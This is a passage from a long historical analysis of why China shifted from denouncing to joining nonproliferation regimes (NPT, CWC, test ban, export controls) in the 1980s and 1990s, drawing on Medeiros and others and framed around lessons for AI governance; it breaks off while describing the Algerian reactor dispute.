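# Why China Moved from Criticising to Adopting Nonproliferation Controls in the 1990s, and Which Causes Could Apply to AI

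## The nonproliferation regimes and China's objections to them

Nonproliferation means efforts to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the missiles that carry them, from spreading to more countries. For most of the Cold War, the People's Republic of China denounced these efforts or stayed out of them. In the 1990s, however, it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992, signed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1993 and ratified it in 1997, and made a series of promises to the United States about missile and nuclear exports. By the end of 1998 it had issued its first written export controls, which are national rules that require a licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad.

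Scholars and officials have variously attributed China's adoption of nonproliferation controls to concern for its reputation and security, American sanctions, the offer of trade, and the slow education of Chinese officials in a subject few of them had known. People who ask whether China might accept limits on artificial intelligence tend to cite the same causes, so it matters which cause influenced which decision. Medeiros (2002), *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, is a detailed study of the change, a London School of Economics dissertation that uses information from dozens of Chinese scholars and officials.

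### Treaties open to all and groups open to a few

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, has two classes of member. A state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 joins as a nuclear-weapon state and keeps its arsenal. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (in the Soviet Union's place), Britain, France and China, which first tested a bomb in 1964. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, the five undertake to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. China was therefore eligible to join as a nuclear-weapon state throughout the more than twenty years it spent attacking the treaty.

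The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the bargain through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection. A state under safeguards measures its nuclear material and reports its records, which inspectors then compare with what they find on visits. Members without the bomb must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states need not accept any at home, but like other members they may export nuclear material to states without the bomb only if safeguards apply to it. A known weakness is that inspectors follow the material a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite inspections.

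The CWC, in force since 29 April 1997, sets the same rules for all members. Each must give up chemical weapons and destroy any stocks it holds, and each may request a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspect site in another member state. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the treaty was the first to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction under strict verification, and it had 193 parties by July 2025. Medeiros points out that the CWC requires its members to have export control regulations, while the NPT does not. China was therefore preparing to meet a treaty duty when it wrote its chemical controls, but its nuclear controls need another explanation because no treaty text required them.

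Both treaties are open to any state. A supplier group is a different kind of body: an informal club of exporting states that agree on what not to sell. Its members write the control list among themselves, decide by consensus whom to admit, and enforce the list through their own national laws. Five such groups matter here:

- the Zangger Committee, which spells out the nuclear goods that NPT members may export only under safeguards
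- the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which covers nuclear goods more widely
- the Australia Group, for chemical and biological goods
- the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987
- the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and weapons uses

In 1996 the US Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* observed that the MTCR is a set of guidelines, not a treaty. China's missile exports had therefore broken Chinese promises and US laws, but no international treaty. Medeiros adds that neither the NPT nor the MTCR has an explicit enforcement mechanism. He thinks American policy was partly an attempt to fill that gap, which is one reason the United States features so much in this history.

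### From breaking the monopoly to the pledge of 1984

China at first held that more nuclear powers would make the world safer. Zhou Enlai, then premier, said in 1961 that "if all countries have nuclear weapons, the possibility of nuclear wars would decrease." Officials claimed that any sovereign state had a legal right to build the bomb, and that the spread of nuclear weapons would break the superpowers' monopoly and push them towards disarmament. A former US negotiator recalls the declared policy of those years in much the same terms in *China and Non-Proliferation* (The National Interest, 2003).

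In August 1963 the Chinese government argued that nuclear weapons helped peace if socialist countries had them and endangered it if imperialist countries did, so the more socialist countries had them the better. In Medeiros's reading, this ideology was a secondary reason for China's opposition to nonproliferation. China opposed it mainly because it was building its own bomb and wanted no constraints while it did so. China also had reason to want a bomb, since by one count the United States had threatened it with nuclear attack seven times during the 1950s.

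The timing supports him. Chinese opposition was fiercest before the country's first nuclear test in 1964 and softened soon after it. In 1965 the foreign minister, Chen Yi, said that China would help others with peaceful atomic energy but that it was "unrealistic" to ask it to help make bombs. China reportedly turned down requests for weapons help from Egypt in the late 1960s and Libya in 1970. It promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and in the early 1970s it signed the protocols to the treaty banning them in Latin America. By then China had its own bomb and senior officials were saying openly that they feared a Japanese one, so it had less reason to argue that every country should have the weapon.

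China still attacked the NPT. In June 1968 the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, called the treaty "a big nuclear collusion" between the United States and the Soviet Union and an "indenture" that they were imposing on everyone else. China objected that the treaty was unequal because it denied nuclear weapons to weak states while letting strong ones keep theirs.

Chinese officials based their criticism on the claim that vertical proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals, causes horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to new states. They argued that states build bombs because the superpowers threaten them, so nobody can stop the spread until the superpowers disarm. Their evidence was China's own history, and the argument is persuasive as an account of China in the 1950s. It is weaker as a general rule because states also arm against their neighbours. Pakistan's programme,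 for example, which China later helped, was a response to India's. The argument also suited China because, as Medeiros notes, it made nonproliferation the superpowers' responsibility and left China with no duty to restrain its own exports.

In 1978 Chinese leaders were still calling the NPT a "conspiracy". China first formally moved away from this opposition in the winter of 1983–84, during talks with the United States on a nuclear cooperation agreement, which American companies needed before they could sell reactors to China. China joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984, after the agency's members approved its application in October 1983. It now said that it would export nuclear goods only for peaceful use, only under IAEA safeguards, and only if the buyer agreed not to pass them on without Chinese consent. It had refused the safeguards condition in 1982.

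That same January Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a toast at the White House, "We do not advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation." He added that China neither engaged in it nor helped other countries develop nuclear weapons. *People's Daily* printed the statement, so it reached a Chinese audience too. US officials noticed that Zhao had spoken only in the present tense and asked for a further assurance. Vice Premier Li Peng gave one a year later, saying that China had no intention "either at present or in the future" of helping non-nuclear countries develop nuclear weapons.

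By 1985 China had accepted the principle of nuclear nonproliferation but still would not sign the NPT. Medeiros attributes the refusal to domestic politics, arguing that signing would have been too visible a break with Mao while Deng Xiaoping was consolidating his power and pushing a disputed economic reform.

### What China sold in the 1980s

China made these promises while its companies were selling nuclear goods widely and with few conditions. Medeiros, relying largely on Leonard Spector's books on nuclear proliferation, lists sales from the early 1980s that carried no safeguards. Argentina bought uranium concentrate, uranium hexafluoride (the gas that enrichment plants process), low-enriched uranium and heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. Brazil bought about 200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. South Africa, which had a dedicated weapons programme, bought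 uranium in both forms and 60 tonnes of heavy water.

China sold India between 130 and 250 tonnes of heavy water from 1982 to 1987, probably for reactors that made plutonium for India's weapons programme. India was a rival that China had fought in a war in 1962, so it is hard to find a strategic reason for the sale. Medeiros takes it as a sign of how strong the commercial motive was. If the dates are right, some of the shipments came after China had promised to put every nuclear export under safeguards.

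China's relationship with Pakistan was more a military partnership than a trade. In a secret assessment of June 1983, the US State Department concluded that China had helped Pakistan try to develop nuclear weapons. Its analysts believed that the two countries had cooperated on producing fissile material, which forms the explosive core of a bomb, and "possibly" on bomb design. Medeiros, drawing on other US data, judges that China probably gave Pakistan a bomb design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. How the arrangement began is less certain. Pakistan's former leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto testified to a momentous agreement with China in June 1976 but never named its subject, and historians have inferred from the context that it concerned the bomb.

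Later in the decade, China sold Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran and, in 1987, CSS-2 intermediate-range ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia. It also agreed to build a reactor in Algeria. Yuan (2002) attributes these exports to strategy as well as money in *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, testimony to a US congressional commission. The Saudi sale, for example, won China diplomatic recognition from Riyadh. The United States complained about such exports but, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, held back until the end of the Cold War because it valued China as a counterweight to Moscow.

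In its first white paper on arms control, published in 1995 and kept online by the Federation of American Scientists, the Chinese government wrote that China "has never exported sensitive technologies" for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel or producing heavy water. That claim is hard to reconcile with the State Department's finding on Pakistan. Most of the nuclear sales did not breach the NPT, however, because China was not yet a member. Joining would make the same trade a violation, so China would have to give it up to comply.

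### The commitments, and five steps for sorting them

Medeiros divides China's movement into five steps. A state accepts the principle of nonproliferation, joins the treaties and begins to limit exports, complies with what it has joined, writes its commitments into domestic regulations, and finally supports the regime in international forums. He calls the sequence "notional" and gives no dates, so the numbers in the table below are an interpretation. The table includes the Biological Weapons Convention, which China joined on 15 November 1984 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2026), and the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear test explosions but is not yet in force.

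| Date | What China did | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | Joined the IAEA; Zhao Ziyang said that China does not help others develop nuclear weapons | 1 | Medeiros |
| November 1984 | Acceded to the Biological Weapons Convention | 2 | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| 1988 | Signed an agreement with the IAEA on voluntary safeguards at some civilian plants, which it had offered in 1985 | 1 | Federation of American Scientists |
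| November 1991 | Undertook to report larger nuclear exports and imports to the IAEA | 2 | Federation of American Scientists |
| February 1992 | Promised to abide by the original 1987 MTCR guidelines | 2 | Yuan |
| March 1992 | Acceded to the NPT | 2 | Yuan |
| January 1993 | Signed the CWC | 2 | Yuan |
| October 1994 | Reaffirmed the missile promise in a joint statement with the United States | 3 | Yuan |
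| May 1995 | Supported the indefinite extension of the NPT | 5 | Yuan |
| December 1995 | Issued regulations on chemical exports | 4 | Yuan |
| May 1996 | Promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards | 3 | Yuan |
| September 1996 | Signed the CTBT | 2 | Yuan |
| April 1997 | Ratified the CWC | 2 | Yuan |
| September 1997 | Issued regulations on nuclear exports | 4 | Yuan |
| October 1997 | Joined the Zangger Committee | 2 | Yuan |
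| Autumn 1997 | Agreed to begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | 3 | The National Interest |
| June 1998 | Issued regulations on dual-use nuclear goods and extended its chemical controls | 4 | Yuan |

China signed the CWC on 13 January 1993, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it came into force and the same day as the United States. These were separate decisions, since a signature only announces an intention and ratification makes the treaty binding. An explanation of the signature has to fit the conditions of early 1993, when China was still repairing its standing after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but the same explanation need not apply to the ratification.

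Separating the steps is useful because each demands different things of a government. A government can accept a principle just by stating it, even in a toast. Joining a treaty brings standing, but complying means telling a company to give up a sale or telling an ally it can't have the goods. Regulations require officials who can draw up a control list and run a licensing office. Medeiros also expects the causes to differ from step to step. He credits US policy above all with China's compliance and its written regulations, and he treats China's institutional capacity as a separate limit on what American pressure could achieve.

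China did not take the steps in order. It backed the permanent extension of the NPT in May 1995, two years before it had nuclear export regulations. Also in 1995, a Chinese company sold ring magnets, a component for enriching uranium, to Pakistan's programme. China made promises on missiles in 1992 and 1994 but published no regulations until 2002. Whatever led China to control nuclear exports evidently had less effect on its missile exports. Medeiros likewise concludes that US policy influenced China less on missiles than on nuclear exports.

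### Objections that outlived accession

China put its objections in writing when it joined the treaties. The CWC entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database includes the declarations China made at signature and at ratification. In 1993 China called on members to help trade in chemistry for peaceful purposes and added, "All export controls inconsistent with the Convention should be abolished." China named no one, but the obvious target was the Australia Group, whose members ran chemical export controls outside the treaty.

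In its 1997 declaration, China no longer demanded abolition. It said instead that the convention should become "the effective legal basis for regulating trade" in chemicals among its members. The tone was milder, but China was still making much the same claim, that a treaty open to all countries should set the rules rather than a club of suppliers. Its language on challenge inspections hardened. In 1993 it had warned that members should not abuse them, and in 1997 it was "firmly opposed" to any abuse that endangered its sovereignty and security.

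The 1995 white paper contains the nuclear version of the complaint. By then China no longer called the NPT a fraud and endorsed all three of its aims, which it listed as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, speeding up disarmament and promoting peaceful nuclear cooperation. But it objected to a "double standard" by which some states used nonproliferation as a pretext to hold back peaceful nuclear energy in developing countries. This objection resembles a buyer's grievance against a cartel, in which the sellers agree in private on what to withhold and give their customers no vote.

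In 1996 China belonged to none of the five supplier groups. It joined the Zangger Committee the next year, which fits the pattern because the committee interprets an obligation in the NPT that China had already accepted. In 2001 Yuan found that China still criticised the other four groups but had been copying their lists. The control list in its 1997 nuclear regulations was identical to that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its 1998 chemical controls included the dual-use chemicals on the Australia Group's list.

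Commercial interest explains China's objections at least as well as the view that China objected to who made the rules but had little quarrel with their content. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed in 1992 to sell reactors only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Pakistan did not, and China was building a reactor there. Yuan argues that the restraint of MTCR members had also left China a niche in the missile market, which it would have lost by joining. China could adopt a list of controlled goods and still keep these customers, whereas joining a group would have meant accepting conditions on the buyers as well.

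China later moved closer to the export control groups despite its objection. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It also applied to join the MTCR after issuing missile regulations that roughly parallel the group's own, but a study published by the UK government records that the members had not invited it in, so staying outside was no longer only China's choice. China remains outside the Australia Group, although NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, from a US research organisation, describes regular consultations since 2006 and Chinese controls in line with the group's lists. China Daily's *White Paper on Arms Control* (2005), a reprint of an official text, still distinguished treaties from export control groups, claiming that China had "joined" every nonproliferation treaty and had "exchanges and cooperation" with the groups.

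Twenty years later, China's government is making nearly the same complaint again. In a 2025 white paper excerpted in China Daily, it accuses "a handful of countries" of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of science and technology in the name of nonproliferation. In the full text, available from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government extends the argument to outer space, cyberspace and AI. It rejects "discriminatory and exclusive rules" written by blocs of countries, denies that such rules can justify sanctions, and asks for the United Nations to take the central role in writing common rules.

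## Why China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Li Peng, China's premier, announced in August 1991 that China had decided in principle to join the NPT. The standing committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the decision on 29 December, and China formally joined on 9 March 1992.

China's three main treaty commitments of the 1990s restricted it to different degrees. The NPT let China keep its nuclear arsenal, the CWC required it to admit foreign inspectors, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), the last of the three, prohibited nuclear tests that its weapons scientists still wanted. Concern for reputation could easily explain why China would sign a treaty that required little of it. It is a bolder claim that this concern led China to give up something its military valued, and the CTBT is the best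 evidence on that point.

### How China came to accept the NPT

Chinese officials had begun to debate joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty by late 1987 or early 1988, according to Medeiros, who reconstructed the debate from interviews in several ministries and a few published articles. The official position was still that the treaty was unfair. But some people in China's growing arms control community had noticed that their government was rejecting it on ideological grounds, even though China would give up nothing by joining because it had already promised most of what the treaty required.

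Joining the NPT would constrain China slightly, by turning its promise to export only under safeguards into a legal obligation. China's existing promises were political statements that it could interpret for itself. In 1991, for instance, it defended building a reactor in Algeria without safeguards by saying that the two governments had signed their agreement in February 1983, before China joined the IAEA. The legal obligation would restrict the nuclear companies' foreign trade but not China's own weapons.

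The biggest potential sacrifice in joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, ending help to Pakistan's bomb programme, had also shrunk by then. Medeiros judges that this help did the most damage in the early 1980s and was limited in the second half of the decade. Pakistan probably completed its first nuclear device in 1989. So when China was considering a ban on helping other states build the bomb, it had already given its closest partner most of the help that mattered.

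China's oldest argument against the Non-Proliferation Treaty was that the superpowers had to disarm first, and in the late 1980s they began to, which strengthened the case for joining. In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union declared jointly that neither could win a nuclear war. In 1987 they signed a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, in 1990 the two alliances agreed to limit conventional forces in Europe, and talks on long-range nuclear weapons were going well. Medeiros found that this progress was especially important in persuading the Chinese military. The superpowers still had tens of thousands of warheads, so China could have kept objecting, but the progress let it change position without conceding that its old position had been wrong.

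Developing countries, for which China claimed to speak, were also joining the NPT. Egypt, Vietnam, North Korea, Colombia and Saudi Arabia all joined in the 1980s, which made it hard for China to keep describing the treaty as something powerful states had forced on weaker ones. Colonel Zou Yunhua, an arms control specialist in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wrote in 1990 that most non-nuclear states had renounced nuclear weapons in the hope of disarmament and help with peaceful nuclear energy. She credited the treaty with restraining "threshold states", those close to having a weapon.

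Some Chinese writers had meanwhile started to treat proliferation as a danger to China itself. Medeiros cites a 1988 article by Yu Zhiyong in the journal *Shijie Jingji yu Zhengzhi* (World Economics and Politics) for the view that the NPT would help keep Japan or Taiwan from acquiring nuclear weapons. Zou warned that civilian nuclear technology overlaps with weapons technology, that much of the necessary equipment was on sale around the world, and that bomb designs and manufacturing methods were leaking.

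Fourth, the United States had made NPT membership a key condition for putting the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement into effect. China's nuclear industry was still at an early stage and wanted to buy American reactors, so its officials supported joining.

In August 1990 China sent diplomats to observe the NPT's fourth review conference, one of the meetings members hold every five years. They could see how the conference worked and judge the treaty's prospects before 1995, when members had to decide whether to extend it. Shortly before the conference, Zou wrote that the treaty had "quite some defects" but was still the pillar of the nonproliferation regime. By then China had moved from denouncing the NPT to weighing its merits, and the main uncertainty was when it would join.

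### Isolation, new members and Iraq

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and the United States, Japan and the European powers responded by suspending aid, loans and high-level visits. Many accounts of China's decision to join the NPT start with these events. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), call it "no coincidence" that China signed during its diplomatic offensive after Tiananmen. In his dissertation, Medeiros says the effort to escape isolation was the proximate cause of the decision and particularly influenced senior leaders. He considers China's willingness to abstain when the UN Security Council authorised force against Iraq part of the same effort.

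The debate was at least a year old when the killings took place, so isolation can't be why officials reconsidered the treaty. But it can explain why the leadership approved a controversial step in 1991 when it might have waited until the 1995 conference.

The timing supports that narrower claim. China made its announcement during a visit by Toshiki Kaifu, Japan's prime minister and the first G7 leader to come to Beijing since the killings. Kaifu had come partly to press China on arms sales and nuclear proliferation, and Li Peng said afterwards that relations with Japan had "returned to normal".

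Aid was also at stake. Japan provided about 70 per cent of China's development aid and had suspended much of it in 1989. During the visit Kaifu offered $1.5 million in emergency flood relief, and the two sides discussed about $6 billion for economic and agricultural projects. China was repairing its image with a government that could reward it with aid, so the episode doesn't show whether its leaders wanted respect, aid or both.

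Two more states had moved towards the treaty in the summer of 1991. France had refused to join since 1968, as China had, but announced in June that it would, without telling Beijing first. South Africa, which had bought unsafeguarded uranium from China, joined in July. Once France joined, China would be the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty, and the other prominent non-members would include India, Pakistan and Israel.

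Medeiros argues that France's move only hastened a decision China was bound to take, and rejects the common view that it was decisive. The three years of debate beforehand fit his argument. In the same month as the French announcement, senior Chinese officials told Reginald Bartholomew, the US State Department's top arms control official, that China was "seriously considering" signing, which Medeiros interprets as a diplomatic way of saying that a decision was imminent. The gradual growth in the treaty's membership probably did more than the French announcement, because for a decade it had been undermining China's claim that the treaty was illegitimate.

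The exposure of Iraq's secret programme is a weaker explanation. Inspectors uncovered the programme's extent in the summer of 1991, but the Chinese articles on the dangers of proliferation date from 1988 and 1990. The exposure may therefore have reinforced China's worry, but it could not have created it. Also, the fear that Medeiros reports was about China's own region, above all Japan and Taiwan.

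China's exports that autumn suggest even the reinforcement was slight. In October 1991, two months after the announcement on the NPT, China agreed to supply Iran with a small calutron, an electromagnetic machine for separating isotopes. Iraq had used similar technology in its attempt to enrich uranium for a bomb. China's foreign ministry said the Iranian machine was for medicine, research and training and would be under safeguards, so the sale may not have broken any promise. But a government newly alarmed by events in Iraq would have had reason to hesitate over this machine.

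### How far the United States influenced the decision

Although Medeiros is the leading advocate of the view that US policy changed China's conduct on nonproliferation, he gives it little credit for China's decision to join these two treaties. In a table that sorts China's commitments by the degree of American influence, he lists NPT and CWC membership under "No US Policy Influence". He adds in a footnote that joining the NPT "had little to do with specific US policies" and resulted from China's changing view of arms control trends, the treaty's international support and its value to China's security.

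Elsewhere in the dissertation he is less categorical. He names the IAEA and the NPT as the two best cases for the theory that China was bound to accept nonproliferation as it integrated with the rest of the world, but says US policy "played a facilitating role" even in those cases. In another table he lists China's joining the NPT alongside American threats of sanctions. He also says the American condition on nuclear trade "galvanized" the nuclear industry's support for the treaty.

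His definitions can reconcile these statements. He calls American influence "major" if the change would probably not have happened without it, and "supportive" if it made a change already under way faster or deeper. There is little sign that American influence on the NPT decision was major. Chinese officials began the debate themselves, the superpowers' progress on disarmament was not a policy aimed at China, and Japan provided the occasion for the announcement. But an American condition that won over China's nuclear industry fits the definition of supportive influence quite well, provided that the industry had some weight in the decision.

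Medeiros seems unsure how much the nuclear industry influenced China's decision to join the NPT. In his introduction he says that newer research undermines the political scientist Hu Weixing's claim that the industry was central to the change in China's policy, yet he refers readers to Hu for the industry's part in the NPT debate. The industry's motives were mixed, since its companies kept seeking business in Iran, Algeria and Pakistan after China joined.

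The United States also pressed China harder in the months before the announcement than the label "no influence" suggests. The Algerian reactor became public in April 1991, while Congress was arguing over China's trade status, and Bartholomew's visit in June was partly about that reactor. Joining the NPT was an obvious way to answer American doubts about China's intentions. But no direct evidence shows that Chinese leaders reasoned this way, and the debate and the observer mission both came before the dispute. The United States seems to have played only a small role, in the timing and in the nuclear industry's support.

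Medeiros keeps his general argument in his later book, *Reluctant Restraint* (2007). The Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the book, also titled *Reluctant Restraint*, reports that he credits American diplomacy with a "significant and enduring role" in China's gradual recognition of the dangers of proliferation. That recognition was one of the four motives for joining the NPT, so American diplomacy may have contributed indirectly. But his claim is about how Chinese officials' thinking changed over two decades, and it doesn't overturn his earlier finding that specific US policies had little to do with the accession.

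### Why the Chemical Weapons Convention was easier

China had fewer reasons to object to the CWC than to the NPT. Because the CWC treats all its members alike, China could support it without contradicting its old complaint that the NPT did not. China was also unlikely to stay out because so many countries were joining, with 130 signing in the first three days.

China had also helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention. Beijing had no say in the text of the NPT, because Taiwan still held China's seat at the United Nations when other governments negotiated it in the 1960s. But the People's Republic joined the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, in 1980 and was there throughout the decade in which the conference drafted the convention. Chinese diplomats had years to argue over the details and understood what they were accepting.

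China also had a practical reason to join the CWC, apart from how membership would look. The Japanese army used poison gas in China during the war of 1937–45 and left large numbers of chemical shells behind when it surrendered. The CWC obliges each member to destroy any chemical weapons it abandoned on another member's territory. Joining therefore gave China a legal claim on Japan, which later agreed to pay for clearing the shells.

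Inspection was the difficulty for China, whose forces have traditionally regarded secrecy as a form of deterrence because an enemy who doesn't know what they have must allow for the worst. Sha Zukang, China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, argued in 1996 that "absolute military transparency" was impossible. The CWC provides for both routine visits to declared chemical plants and challenge inspections, which helps to explain why China repeatedly warned that inspections could be abused. Gill and Medeiros count China's ratification of the CWC in 1997 as only the second time, after the CTBT, that it agreed in a multilateral treaty to a limit on its own weapons that others could verify.

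In Medeiros's table, American policy had no influence on China's decision to join the Chemical Weapons Convention or to adopt the export laws it requires, but it had a major influence on China's decision to control chemicals that are not on the convention's list. China seems to have accepted the treaty's obligations for its own reasons and gone further only when the United States pressed it to.

### What China gave up in the test ban

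Before 1996 China had signed several agreements banning nuclear weapons from particular places, including the treaties on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica. Gill and Medeiros point out that none of these restricted China's existing weapons or how it deployed them. China had also stayed out of talks on reducing arsenals. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining once the superpowers had halved theirs. By 1988, when cuts were expected, it was asking instead for "drastic" or "substantial" reductions.

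The CTBT was different because a country that can't test has trouble developing new warheads. *The National Interest* describes the treaty as particularly tough for China, the only one of the five nuclear powers that still needed to test. By the end of the negotiations, China had carried out 45 tests since 1964, while the United States had carried out more than a thousand. China's arsenal was also small. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (Lewis 2004) put it at about 80 deployed warheads, all for land-based missiles and kept in storage.

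China's small arsenal is evidence both for and against the view that a test ban required a large sacrifice. With so few warheads, China needed to be confident that each would work, and testing was the surest way to check. But Lewis argues that China chose to keep its force small over long periods, even as its view of the threats it faced changed. A government content with a modest deterrent loses less from a test ban than one that wants to match its rivals.

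China's military and its weapons laboratories thought China would give up a lot by signing the treaty. They argued that the country was "not technically ready" to sign, though they didn't oppose the treaty itself. The United States had far more test data and was spending heavily on ways to keep its warheads reliable without further explosions. Chinese strategists also worried that if the United States built effective missile defences, China would need better weapons to be sure it could retaliate. Some civilians had doubts too. In early 1996 Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, called the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions "unreasonable".

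The pace of testing suggests how seriously the government took these concerns. China tested six times between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its average rate, while its diplomats were negotiating the test ban in Geneva. Two of the tests fell in July or August, outside the usual testing season. China had tested about as often in the late 1970s, with nine tests in 38 months according to Gill and Medeiros's figures, but this time its scientists were working to a deadline.

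Chinese negotiators may have been buying time for more nuclear tests. They asked for an exception for "peaceful nuclear explosions", meaning blasts for purposes such as excavation, which are hard to tell apart from weapons tests. They also objected to the verification rules. Both positions slowed the talks. In early June 1996 China announced that it would conduct one more test and then stop, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections.

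### Pressure from abroad and the decision to sign

By then China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had last tested in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. France had paused in late 1991, then held a final series of six tests between September 1995 and January 1996. During those months China was not the only country testing, but the French tests drew protests across the Asia-Pacific and made any further test more conspicuous. In December 1995 China voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that called for an end to testing. The vote was damaging because the Chinese government had long presented itself as the champion of disarmament.

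Between 1994 and 1996 three nearby countries, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, also formally protested about the effects of China's nuclear test site at Lop Nor, in its far west, and people demonstrated outside the Chinese embassies in their capitals. Jiang Zemin, China's president, said that China "fully understands" their environmental concerns, but denied there was evidence of harm.

Japan went further and suspended the grant portion of its aid after the Chinese test of May 1995. In August, after its parliament passed a resolution of protest, it froze grants for the rest of the year. It did not cut its low-interest loans, which made up most of the aid. Some analysts believe that China called off a test planned for that autumn to avoid a deeper cut and to calm its neighbours.

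The United States also contributed to the outcome, though less publicly. Medeiros (2001), in *The Nonproliferation Review*, considered the treaty a joint achievement of the American and Chinese governments, whose positions had looked irreconcilable when the talks opened in 1994.

Within the Chinese government, the foreign ministry argued that refusing to sign would put China's standing as a responsible great power at risk and limit its diplomatic options. It also promised practical gains from signing, including a calmer international environment for economic growth and more pressure on the United States and Russia to disarm. Some military officers agreed, including Zou Yunhua, who had written in 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development".

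The leadership sided with the foreign ministry over the military, which had advised it to continue testing. China carried out its last declared test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium the same day. It described the decision partly as a response to appeals from the many states without nuclear weapons. It also paid lengthy tribute in the announcement to the scientists and soldiers who had built the bomb, evidently to make the decision easier for them to accept. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September.

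### Whether status or money moved China

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has made the fullest argument that status was the deciding factor, notably in his book *Social States* (2008). He argues that governments value approval and fear public disapproval for their own sake, much as people in a group do. The effect grows with the size of the audience and is greatest on a state that stands out as the last obstacle to something nearly everyone wants, as China did in 1996. China accepted a limit that its own military regarded as harmful, and Johnston thinks no threat or payment was large enough to explain that decision.

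One objection is that Japan did penalise China by suspending grants. The grants were substantial, and China knew that it could lose the loans as well, since Japan considered suspending them after the July 1996 test. The rewards came soon after China stopped testing. By late 1996 the two countries were negotiating a new loan package of about $5.3 billion, and in March 1997 Japan said that it would restore the grants.

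The timing is evidence against aid as the main cause. China conducted three more nuclear tests after Japan first suspended grants. Chinese leaders had also said from the start of the negotiations that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996. Gill and Medeiros infer that they had decided in principle to sign by 1993 or earlier, at least two years before Japan cut any aid.

But the leaders may have made that early decision believing they would keep some right to test, either through the exception for peaceful explosions or until the treaty came into force. Signing a treaty with a loophole is a smaller step than stopping testing altogether. The leaders decided to stop altogether after the protests, the aid cut and the end of the French series, any of which could have contributed. Japan's suspension of grants is especially hard to classify because it was both a material loss and a public rebuke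 from an important neighbour.

China may have given up less than its military claimed, which is a more serious problem for Johnston. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress published the Cox Report, which alleged that China had stolen secret information about American warheads, including the most advanced, the W-88. China denied the theft and said that it had mastered the neutron bomb and the design of smaller warheads on its own in the 1970s and 1980s. If either account is true, China's designs were more advanced than most Western analysts had assumed. Gill and Medeiros suggest that this may have eased the leaders' worries about signing. The six final tests would have helped as well.

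If so, concern for China's image had less to overcome than the military's objections suggest. The foreign ministry's success still shows that this concern could outweigh the armed forces' advice on a matter central to their work. Gill and Medeiros add, however, that the ministry won the argument by appealing to national interest rather than shared security. China then signed the treaty but, like the United States, has not ratified it.

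## US pressure over nuclear and chemical exports

American policy had little influence on China's decisions to join the NPT and the CWC, but much more on how China interpreted its promises once a Chinese company made a doubtful sale. Three disputes over such sales became public confrontations: one about a reactor in Algeria in 1991, one about a cargo ship called the *Yinhe* in 1993, and one about magnets for Pakistan's uranium centrifuges in 1996. The Algerian and Pakistani disputes ended with new commitments on safeguards, while the *Yinhe* dispute ended with China demanding an apology.

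### The annual vote on China's trade

China had more to lose from these disputes than the sales were worth, because Congress could bring them into its yearly debate over China's most-favoured-nation (MFN) status. MFN status is the normal tariff treatment that the United States gives most of its trading partners. The president had to renew China's status every year, and Congress could then try to overturn the renewal or attach conditions. Without it, Chinese goods would have faced much higher tariffs in one of China's most important export markets.

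After the Tiananmen killings, the US debate about China covered human rights, trade practices and weapons sales together. People who wanted to restrict all of China's trade could now win votes by pointing to a reactor contract that would once have interested only specialists. Medeiros recounts that in 1991 Senator Joseph Biden called China a "rogue elephant" and asked Congress to link China's MFN status directly to its conduct on proliferation.

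American diplomats therefore did not need to threaten China's MFN status themselves, because Congress might withdraw it. Withdrawal was a clumsy penalty that would have punished every Chinese exporter for the acts of one state company, and the White House did not want to use it. But Chinese leaders could not be sure how Congress would vote.

### The reactor in Algeria

In early 1991 US satellites spotted a heavy-water reactor that China had been building in the Algerian desert for three years. The IAEA did not know about it. Its advertised size of 10–15 megawatts was normal for research, but the cooling towers looked large enough for a much bigger reactor. The site was far from any city and had no power lines, and heavy-water reactors are well suited to making plutonium for weapons.

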